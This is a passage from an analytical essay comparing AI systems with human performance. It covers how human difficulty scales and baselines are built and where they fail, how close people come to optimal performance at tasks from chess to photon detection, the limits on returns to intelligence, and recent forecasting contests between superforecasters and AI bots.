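None of these collections sampled the whole world, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate worldwide success rates. In one question from PISA, a test for 15-year-olds, pupils use a formula to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. Only 19 per cent succeeded, which would put the question at level 0.72. The model receives the question, this success rate and a description of the pupils, then estimates the worldwide rate, allowing for schooling, forgetting, age and health. If it estimated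 8 per cent, the level would rise to 1.10.

To check such estimates, Romero and colleagues gave models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and had them predict the results of the whole sample. This worked well on ICAR, a set of short reasoning puzzles. The models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, a school test of mathematics and science in dozens of countries, the error was 12 to 16 points, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with actual success rates. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the ranking of questions worse.

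The failures followed a pattern, with correlations averaging about 0.59 for a cluster of mostly Western and English-speaking countries and about 0.02 for a cluster that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the whole world. The check is also easier than the real task of estimating worldwide results, because the members of each subgroup belong to the sample that the model has to predict. No worldwide results exist to check the final estimates against.

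The most useful result from Romero and colleagues is that success becomes rarer at different rates on different ability scales. Each step up the original scales was supposed to make success ten times rarer. By the language models' estimates, a step in volume, meaning how long a task takes a competent person, makes success about 32 times rarer, while a step makes it about 5 times rarer in knowledge and only 1.6 times rarer in comprehension. Level 4 is therefore much rarer on some scales than on others. After adjusting for this, Romero and colleagues report that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. The exact rates are uncertain because some of the fits are loose, and the scale for understanding other minds had so few hard questions that its fitted line sloped the wrong way. Samples of real people from more countries would improve the scales more than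 better language models would.

### What goes wrong with human baselines

Most published comparisons use a much simpler baseline, often the average of whichever people were easiest to recruit. Romero and colleagues mention graduate students, the researchers' own collaborators, and crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. They also cite a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and others, which found comparisons that used small samples, gave people and models different questions, or reported no margin of error.

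When researchers compare an AI system with only a few specialists, its lead may be due to chance. If specialists' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five specialists has a standard error of 15/√5, or about 7 points. A system that beats this average by 5 points may be ahead only because of which five people were tested. With a hundred specialists, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the same lead would be fairly convincing.

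Low effort can lower a human baseline as much as low ability. A crowd worker who gets a few pence per question, right or wrong, earns the most by answering quickly, so the average score may reflect the pay more than what people can do. Bonuses for correct answers would help. Brief instructions can also lower scores. Developers often show a model several solved examples before the test, while a person who gets only a one-line description has to work out what the task is.

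Access to tools can favour either side. A model that can run code may beat a person without a calculator, and a person with a search engine may beat a model that lacks one. How people perform with tools or in teams is a separate subject, but a baseline should at least state which tools its participants could use. Faulty answer keys, as in the headroom example, can also favour the machine. A simple precaution is to have specialists recheck every question on which several people gave the same "wrong" answer.

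Better reporting would reveal many of these faults. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. They should also list any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why there was no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable differences. It suggests that developers copy each other's best practices and use the standard as a checklist.

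Even a carefully measured baseline can mislead if the test's designers chose the questions because they were hard for machines. *SuperGLUE* (2019) selected its language tasks partly by the gap between people and the models of the time, which trailed by nearly 20 points. Humanity's Last Exam went further by collecting questions from nearly 1,000 specialists and rejecting any that a leading model answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that low scores were intended. At the launch in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7 per cent and its stronger o1 model 8 per cent. If the organisers had instead rejected every question that a particular panel of professors could answer, those professors would have scored close to zero. Such tests are useful for tracking later progress, but their first results are weak evidence of how far AI is behind people.

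### The case against a human yardstick

Some writers think that human tests are the wrong instrument, even when researchers apply them carefully. Ward A, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an objective measure might already put GPT-4 far above human intelligence. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and Ward A notes that even GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor, was better at this than people. If a sentence describes a rainy day in Nairobi, "the capital of", people test whether the model can name the country because they think that is the part that matters. The model trains just as much on predicting "rainy" and "capital", but gets no credit for predicting those words. On the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 27 per cent.

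Ward A is right that people test only the part of a model's abilities that interests them. But the untested abilities don't necessarily amount to greater intelligence, since predicting words is only one task. Ward A replies that this task contains a huge variety of sub-problems, which may well be true. Still, someone would have to test the model on other tasks to show that its solutions to those sub-problems carry over.

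Human tests can also make AI look more capable than it is. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe how intelligence testing developed in schools that valued written answers to set questions, and how this shaped the way people judge AI. Language models learn mostly from written text, so written exams suit them especially well. Pothos and Widdows also note that we don't call a pigeon intelligent for finding its way home over 100 kilometres, because nearly every pigeon can do it. Similarly, examiners rarely test abilities that nearly every person has. We can rely on a person who passes a law exam to notice that a client is crying, but a machine that passes may not, and the exam doesn't test for it. An ordinary Go exam would also have missed KataGo's weakness with rings of stones.

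In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence without mentioning people, as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their definition has the advantage of treating every kind of mind alike. But someone still has to decide how much each environment counts, and most of the environments one could describe have nothing to do with hospitals or building sites. Fletcher and Khan add that the definition leaves out the resource limits that any real system faces.

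The main argument for measuring AI against people is that humans are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, "the only existing example of general intelligence". People do a very wide range of tasks, so we know that the human set of abilities is enough for them. Some of these abilities may be unnecessary, as KataGo's success without a basic Go skill suggests, so a low score on one is weak evidence that a machine cannot do some job. High scores on all of them are stronger evidence that it can, though it could still fail because it lacks an ability that nobody thought to test.

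There is also some evidence that the comparison works in practice. Romero and colleagues cite studies of simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which models failed more often as measured difficulty rose, and other studies in which models succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. We would not expect this if human difficulty were unrelated to machine performance. The relation is only a tendency, however, and it does not show how models would perform against an opponent who looks for the exceptions.

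AI that may take over some work should be measured against the people who do that work now, because they are the alternative to using it. How much the AI differs from people hardly matters to this choice. Burnell and colleagues accept that tests of separate faculties cannot replace testing the whole system in the setting where people will use it. A company that wants to know whether AI can handle its customers' complaints should give the same complaints to the AI and to its present staff, and then ask the customers how well each handled them.

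## At which tasks are people close to the best possible performance?

How much a company could gain from giving work to AI depends partly on how far people fall short of the best possible performance. This gap, called headroom, varies enormously between tasks. Nobody has measured it for most ordinary work, but rough figures exist for tasks where researchers know the best possible score or have a system that far outperforms people.

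| Task | What people achieve | Best known or possible | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Never lose | Never lose | 0 |
| Shortest round trip through ten points | A few per cent too long | Exact answer | Roughly 0.04 |
| Shapes of difficult proteins | About 40 out of 100, with computers | 87 | At least 0.54 |
| Detecting a single photon | 52 per cent correct | 100 per cent | 0.96 |
| Chess against the best program | 0.017 points a game | 0.5 points | About 0.97 |
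| Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand | Almost never correct | Always correct | Almost 1 |

### Where people are already close to the limit

People do most errands almost as well as possible, so these tasks belong near the top of the table. One example from AI Impacts is writing down a phone number. Guessing all ten digits would almost never work, so someone who takes down 99 numbers in 100 correctly has a headroom of 0.01. Choosing lunch has a different limit, because the best choice depends on what the diner feels like eating, and the diner usually knows that better than a machine could.

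People also do well at some problems that seem to need a computer. One is finding the shortest round trip through a set of points on a sheet of paper, a classic problem in computer science. Ten points allow 181,440 different round trips. In the 1990s the psychologists James MacGregor and Tom Ormerod gave untrained adults problems with ten or twenty points, and the adults' routes were typically only a few per cent longer than the shortest. Visiting ten random points in random order gives a route about 80 per cent longer than the shortest, so someone whose route is 3 per cent longer has a headroom of 3/80, or about 0.04. People's routes get worse as the number of points grows. The skill probably depends on seeing the whole layout at once, and someone with only a list of distances would probably struggle even with ten points.

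Some perception is close to a physical limit, though only in a restricted sense. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne tested how faint a flash people could see after sitting in the dark. Their observers noticed a flash 60 per cent of the time when between 54 and 148 photons, the smallest units of light, reached the eye. The researchers calculated that the rods, the cells that detect dim light, absorbed only 5 to 14 of these photons. Those few were spread over about 500 rods, so a single photon, the least light any detector could respond to, must be enough to trigger a rod.

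A whole person is much worse at detecting single photons than a rod is, because the eye loses most of the light that enters it. In 2016 Alipasha Vaziri and others sent single photons into the eyes of three volunteers, who had to say in which of two intervals the photon had arrived. They were right about 52 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent when they felt most confident. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a detector that caught every photon would score 100, so the volunteers' headroom was about (100 − 52) / (100 − 50), or 0.96.

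The same restriction applies to the best-known evidence of near-optimal perception. In an experiment that Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published in 2002, people judged which of two ridges was taller by looking, by touching, or by doing both. If the errors of the two senses are independent, the most precise method is to give each sense a weight that reflects its reliability. The combined error is then

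σ²(both) = σ²(sight) × σ²(touch) / (σ²(sight) + σ²(touch))

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that someone's errors have a standard deviation of 3 millimetres by sight and 4 by touch. The best method gives sight 64 per cent of the weight and reduces the combined figure to 2.4 millimetres. Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately and used the results to predict how precise people would be with both. People came close to the prediction, and when the researchers added noise to the picture, they relied more on touch by about the right amount.

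These people made nearly the best possible use of the information from their senses, but a ruler would have been more accurate. Near-optimal perception usually means near-optimal given the noise in our eyes and hands, so a machine with better sensors could do better. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the field in 2018 and found many simple perceptual tasks in which people fall short of even this lower standard.

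### Where people leave a great deal of room

People are far from the best possible performance at long multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers on paper requires multiplying a million pairs of digits and doing about as many additions. At one step per second for eight hours a day, this takes about ten weeks. Someone who slipped once in every 10,000 steps would make about 200 mistakes. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an online essay, the processor in a cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Each step is trivial, but people have to use a large and flexible brain to handle one digit at a time.

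The same essay places chess between arithmetic and the things people do well. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it had 480 custom chess chips and still won only two games to his one, with three draws. Programs are now far stronger, but they cannot get through a lifetime of human chess in a second. According to the essay, this is because chess rewards judgement as well as search.

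Ratings give a rough idea of the present gap. In the Elo system, which awards 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, a player rated d points below an opponent has an

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Magnus Carlsen's highest official rating was 2882, and chess program rating lists put the best programs at around 3600. With a gap of 700 points, Carlsen could expect to score about 0.017 points a game, most likely from three or four draws in a hundred games. A copy of the program would average 0.5 against the original, and random moves would score practically nothing. Carlsen's headroom against this opponent is therefore at least (0.5 − 0.017) / 0.5, or about 0.97, if the ratings are right. Against a beginner, he and the program would both win nearly every game, so his headroom would be close to zero.

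The 700-point gap is uncertain. A rating predicts results only against others in the same pool, and top players hardly ever meet top programs in serious games. The engine lists also use their own hardware, time limits and starting positions. Whoever runs a list could add 200 points to every program on it without changing any prediction about games between those programs. The champion would lose heavily either way, scoring about 0.05 a game if the true gap were 500 points and about 0.006 if it were 900.

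Go programs kept improving long after they surpassed the best people. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading players of his generation, by four games to one. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version by 100 games to none, according to a Quanta Magazine article quoted in Mind Matters (2021). A program able to win 3 per cent of games against AlphaGo Zero would have less than a one in twenty chance of losing all hundred, so the older version was probably at least 600 rating points behind. Lee's level was therefore far below the best possible play. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones suggests that even the programs that replaced AlphaGo are some way from perfect.

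Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, notes that a Rubik's cube can be solved from any starting position in at most 20 moves, whereas the fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50. But the shortest solutions come from a huge lookup table with little underlying structure, while a human method fits in a short booklet. People are therefore far from the best possible performance if the task is to use as few moves as possible, but they may be much closer if the task is to solve the cube with a method that one person can remember.

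Human ability at protein prediction is harder to score, because scientists have always used computers for it. In the decade before AlphaFold, the best teams in a regular international contest scored roughly 40 out of 100 on the hardest class of proteins. The second version of AlphaFold scored 87 in 2020. If 87 were the best possible score and guessing scored zero, those teams' headroom would be (87 − 40) / 87, or 0.54. It would be larger if either the best possible score or the guessing score were higher. An unaided person would have a headroom close to 1.

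Several of these examples are games and puzzles, which are not a representative sample of human activity. In Mind Matters, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Chess and Go players can see every piece on the board, whereas doctors and investors have to act without much of the relevant information. When nobody can get that information, some error is irreducible, so people may be closer to the best possible score than their error rate suggests.

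### What holds brains back

Griffiths explains many features of human intelligence by limits on time, computation and communication. A lifetime provides fewer than a million hours of experience. AlphaGo played the equivalent of many human lifetimes of Go, and OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Someone speaking nonstop would need over 5,000 years to say that many words.

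Each person also has only one brain, of fixed capacity. Griffiths thinks this is why people divide problems into subgoals, such as finishing one side of a Rubik's cube first. A system with enough computation could plan all the way to the end without subgoals. Go experts have described some programs' moves as alien because the experts couldn't find a subgoal behind them. Such a move may serve only to improve the chance of winning slightly, many turns later.

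Communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. People have to teach, write and talk, while developers can copy what one machine has learned to another. We should therefore expect people to fall furthest short of the best possible performance where a task requires more experience than a lifetime provides, more computation than one brain can do, or knowledge spread across many people. Griffiths also compares evolution to pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Evolution had a very long time to prepare people for some kinds of perception, which may be why they do so well at them.

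Slow neurons further limit the brain's computation. According to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a brain cannot rapidly perform any computation that needs more than about a hundred sequential steps. It relies on doing many things at once, which suits recognising a face but not a long calculation in which each step depends on the previous result.

Working memory is another bottleneck. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on the limits that would make a machine more like us, cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold seven concepts in mind, give or take two. It also cites Hick's law, by which the time to make a choice grows in proportion to the information in it. Going from four equally likely options to eight adds about as much time as going from eight to sixteen.

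### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. For example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

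Finger speed doesn't seem to be the main limit on typing, since people also take in information slowly when they only have to memorize it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or about 18 bits per second.

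By contrast, the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit over a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister consider this ratio of roughly 100 million to one largely unexplained. Part of the reason is that people follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a big advantage. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why we can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

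The estimate is less precise than it sounds. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as many as 50 for recognising objects. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle describes the limit more cautiously as less than 50 bits per second. Angle writes for a brain-implant company, which has an interest in a higher figure, but the table supports this wording.

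A second criticism is that the estimate ignores the unconscious signals that let us stand, walk and recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei makes this point in a New York Times article by the science writer Carl Zimmer, excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2024). He calls the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but points out that including the unconscious signals would give a vastly higher rate.

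Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that someone who turns one face of a Rubik's cube has to position the fingers, keep a grip and correct the movement by touch, but only the choice of turn counts towards the 10 bits. A few words can also convey a great deal to a listener who already knows the situation. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. It is still not known whether plans or meanings form faster than people can express them.

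Even with an exact figure, we would know little about how much better people's decisions could be. Bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, regardless of how good the choice is. Choosing among thirty legal moves in a chess position amounts to about 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or the best program. A grandmaster who spends three minutes on that move produces about 0.03 bits per second, but the move may still be brilliant.

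The limit has a clearer effect on tasks with a lot of material to take in. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer would need about 67 hours to read a million words of evidence, and would probably have to skip some of it if they had only a week. Zheng and Meister go further and predict that machines will excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power keeps doubling. This doesn't follow for tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, where more computing power cannot produce better play.

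### The same quality, faster or cheaper

A machine might still play tic-tac-toe in a millionth of a second, and such gains in speed and cost could add up across a whole economy. AI Impacts, which the researcher Katja Grace co-founded, expects that AI that did most human work better or more cheaply would have an economic value at least on the scale of the global labour market, unless the best machines turned out to be only slightly better than people. It acknowledges that some of this value might go to people other than the developers, and that social or legal consequences could weaken the incentive to build such systems.

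Suppose an assistant who earns £15 an hour takes six minutes to book a restaurant, so the booking costs £1.50. A program that gets the same table for 2 pence cuts the cost by a factor of 75 without improving the result. The saving is trivial for one dinner, but a company that makes 100,000 bookings a year would save £148,000.

Low cost also makes more tasks worth doing. Hardly anyone compares every available electricity tariff each morning, because the time would be worth more than the saving. A program that did it for a fraction of a penny could reduce the yearly bill, even if it compared two tariffs no better than a person would. People may therefore have no room to improve at a small task, such as comparing two tariffs, but plenty at the larger task it belongs to, such as keeping the yearly bill low.

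Greater speed helps little when something else determines how long the result takes. If a restaurant opens at seven, booking a table in one second won't get dinner served any earlier. Greater intelligence can also help little when something else limits the result.

### When better answers change little

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the benefits that powerful AI could bring, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes approaching this problem as an economist might, by studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps when everything else stays the same (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator inspired by the essay, lists the five factors he says limit these returns: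 slow experiments, missing data, inherently complex systems, people who resist or have to stay involved, and the laws of physics.

Amodei still expects greater intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, though not around the laws of physics. One reader in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he concedes too much, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of the bottlenecks. This is a fair reply to any claim that the returns to intelligence must stop at some particular level, but it doesn't show that a way around each obstacle exists, or how long a machine would need to find it.

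A neuroscientist and an economist, Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, express the disagreement as a formula. They divide the economy into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, which together produce the output

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of the physical part, and ρ describes how easily one part can replace the other. The two are complements, like planes and pilots, when ρ is negative, and substitutes when it is between 0 and 1. In an example with equal weights, the physical part P stays at 1 and intelligence I starts at 1. If ρ is −1, ten times as much intelligence raises output by 82 per cent, and no amount can more than double it. If ρ is 0.5, ten times as much intelligence makes output 4.3 times as large, and a hundred times as much makes it 30 times as large.

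Kording and Marinescu think the two parts are complements. They cite one study in which cognitive ability declines slightly among the top 3 per cent of earners, and another in which research productivity, the progress made per researcher, falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year. Computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at their peak. In a survey of American adults in late 2024, generative AI saved about 1.4 per cent of working time, averaged over users and non-users.

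This evidence supports diminishing returns, but it is weak evidence about systems far more capable than people. The study of earners compares people with other people, and pay depends on much besides the value of someone's work. Research may be getting less productive because the remaining problems are harder, in which case greater intelligence might be what it needs. An extra percentage point of annual growth would make an economy 22 per cent larger after twenty years than it would otherwise be. The survey measured early use of AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

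The value of ρ can also change. A video call can replace a business trip, and a good simulation can replace some experiments. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the returns to intelligence. We can use the formula to identify what the two sides disagree about, but not to predict how quickly such changes will come.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that returns are also low in long-range strategy. They accept that AI may come to process information far better than people, but argue that this advantage shrinks as plans reach further ahead, because companies and countries become unpredictable for everyone. They compare this to forecasting the weather. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for two more days, but making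 that error a thousand times smaller adds only about twenty.

They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, because an engineer's design can be tested before it is built, while a ten-year strategy can be judged only after ten years. The best chess move may be explainable only through an enormous tree of possible replies, and they doubt that a company's board would follow a business strategy that could be justified only that way. A board would more easily accept proposals that an AI adviser explained in terms of sales or market share.

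Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from the cognitive tests of Swedish army recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for the heads of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

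The same data can support the opposite conclusion. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, while those with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6 above. Scores rise with company size, and larger companies presumably require more long-range planning. Doctors may score higher partly because medical schools select students by examination. None of these averages measures how much better a company would do under a more intelligent leader.

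One reader of the essay replies that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that beats people, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. This is correct, but it doesn't make such a strategy likely. Another reader objects to treating science as short-term work. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before it was clear that the approach would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

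Unpredictability also limits planning more than it limits reacting. A company that cannot foresee next year's prices can still notice changes before its rivals do and respond better each time. If its decisions make it grow 1 per cent faster each month, after ten years it will be 3.3 times as large as it would have been, even if it never made a ten-year plan. Barak and Edelman could answer that a human chief executive with AI staff would have the same advantage. That seems right as long as the staff don't need the executive's approval for more decisions than one person has time to review.

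## Are people already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

Long-range strategy is hard partly because nobody can foresee what rival companies and countries will do. If much of this uncertainty is unavoidable, the best human forecasters may already predict world events about as well as any machine could. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prediction based on this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

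They argue that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many other areas, they think, high irreducible error limits performance, and people are "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They are most confident of this when the trained people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

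Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow, and say this is why machines win at chess. But they consider speed irrelevant in most areas, because few tasks require long calculations or fast reactions. They also admit that their predictions are imprecise. For example, it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading someone. The word "meaningfully" adds to the imprecision. A tie between AI and the best people or a very small AI lead would fit the prediction, so only a clear lead would refute it.

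### What a perfect forecaster would score

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and the Brier score is a common way to grade them. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning, the score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the candidate wins and (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49, if the candidate loses.

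Suppose that 0.7 is the candidate's true probability of winning, in the sense that nobody with the available information could improve on it. The perfect forecast then has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. More generally, if the true probability is p and the forecast is f,

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of the irreducible error and the forecaster's own error. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a perfect forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0.6 has one of 0.22, and a guess of 0.5 has one of 0.25. Someone who says 0.6 therefore has a score only 5 per cent worse than perfect, but their headroom is (0.22 − 0.21) / (0.25 − 0.21), or 0.25, which means that a quarter of the possible improvement over guessing remains.

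Such a small difference is hard to detect, because the forecast of 0.6 scores better than the perfect one whenever the candidate loses. In a contest of 99 separate questions like this, someone who always said 0.6 would beat the perfect forecaster about one time in seven. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error, a common standard for ruling out chance, only after roughly 340 questions. Several of the best-known contests between people and AI have compared them on fewer than 100 questions.

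New information can lower the irreducible error, as a better scanner can in diagnosis. A good private poll might justify giving the same candidate a probability of 0.9, which would cut the irreducible error from 0.21 to 0.09. For the same reason, the irreducible error might be lower for a machine that reads far more than a person can.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. On a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet implies a probability. The other half are about figures in regularly updated data, such as share prices.

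In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced a tie in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is close to 0.05, the usual threshold for claiming a difference.

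Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, since a test with few questions would rarely detect one. The Institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI, and that the margins of error overlap substantially. Cassi's system did rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On the data questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The Institute considers these questions less informative because they reward looking up large amounts of data, which suits AI.

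The human data are the weakest part of the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the Institute has to compare them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it admits is becoming less reliable. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the comparison mainly because the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but this objection is a good one. In earlier randomised trials, teams consistently did better than individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is above all about teams, so AI matching people who work alone doesn't contradict it.

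Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test much judgement. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is closer to sports statistics than to the unfamiliar crises that governments ask about. Good Judgment's third objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench shows forecasters with each market question. The Institute had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

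### How much of the score comes from the market?

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price to find out how much forecasters add to it. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, seemed to beat the market, but chance alone would have produced about two. Dominus takes them somewhat more seriously than two random entries because others had singled them out before the analysis.

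This test is stricter than it sounds because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price shown and more accurate. An entry could therefore do worse than the newer price but better than the older one. But 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than submitting the older price would have. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and copying the price scores about 71, the Institute's own basic models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it, so most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market.

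The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some of their written explanations rely on them, so copying can't easily explain why Cassi's system matched the superforecasters. But copying does make the tie less informative about a ceiling. Two forecasters who start from the same price and adjust it slightly will get similar scores, even if a perfect forecaster could do much better. Half of the market questions also had prices within five points of 0 or 100 per cent, which leaves little room to improve. If an event has a true probability of 3 per cent, a forecast of 5 per cent adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

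Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of an AI system as evidence that people can still improve on the market. The system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions but only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was at times below 90.

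They were right about the cut, but one success is little evidence of good judgement. If the market put the chance of a cut at 92 per cent, their certainty beat its Brier score by only 0.0064. Had there been no cut, their score would have been worse than the market's by about 0.15, enough to cancel the gain from 24 such successes. A long record on these decisions would be much better evidence than the September meeting.

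### Live contests

The forecasting website Metaculus (2026) runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. In February, it projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. A team of ten professionals, the "Pros", and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer new questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the Pros three days for each question, let them discuss it, and hid their forecasts from the bots. The bots had qualified by their results on separate questions.

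For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an event that happened, if the Pros had given it 70 per cent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent probability (Pros: 70 per cent) |
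|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70 |

The spring result had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, equivalent to between 67 and 72 per cent in the last column. This is better evidence of parity than the p-values from ForecastBench, because it makes a large gap in either direction unlikely, at least for the 99 questions that both teams answered and others like them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller difference for summer, with a p-value of 0.935. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, pros still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

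This contest comes closest to testing the forecasting prediction, because it uses trained people who work as a team. The prediction has held so far, since the bots have matched the Pros but not beaten them. Good Judgment's comment in July that the Pros had led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest is now out of date.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, on 5 September 2026. Jeffrey Liang's winning bot beat four start-ups with more than $15 million in funding between them, though he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Some forecasters have changed their minds about AI over the past year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws his earlier view that language models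 couldn't compete with the best people, though he now works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and a season has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Entrants also earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the right answer, so a bot can gain points by checking the news while people sleep, even if its judgement is no better than theirs.

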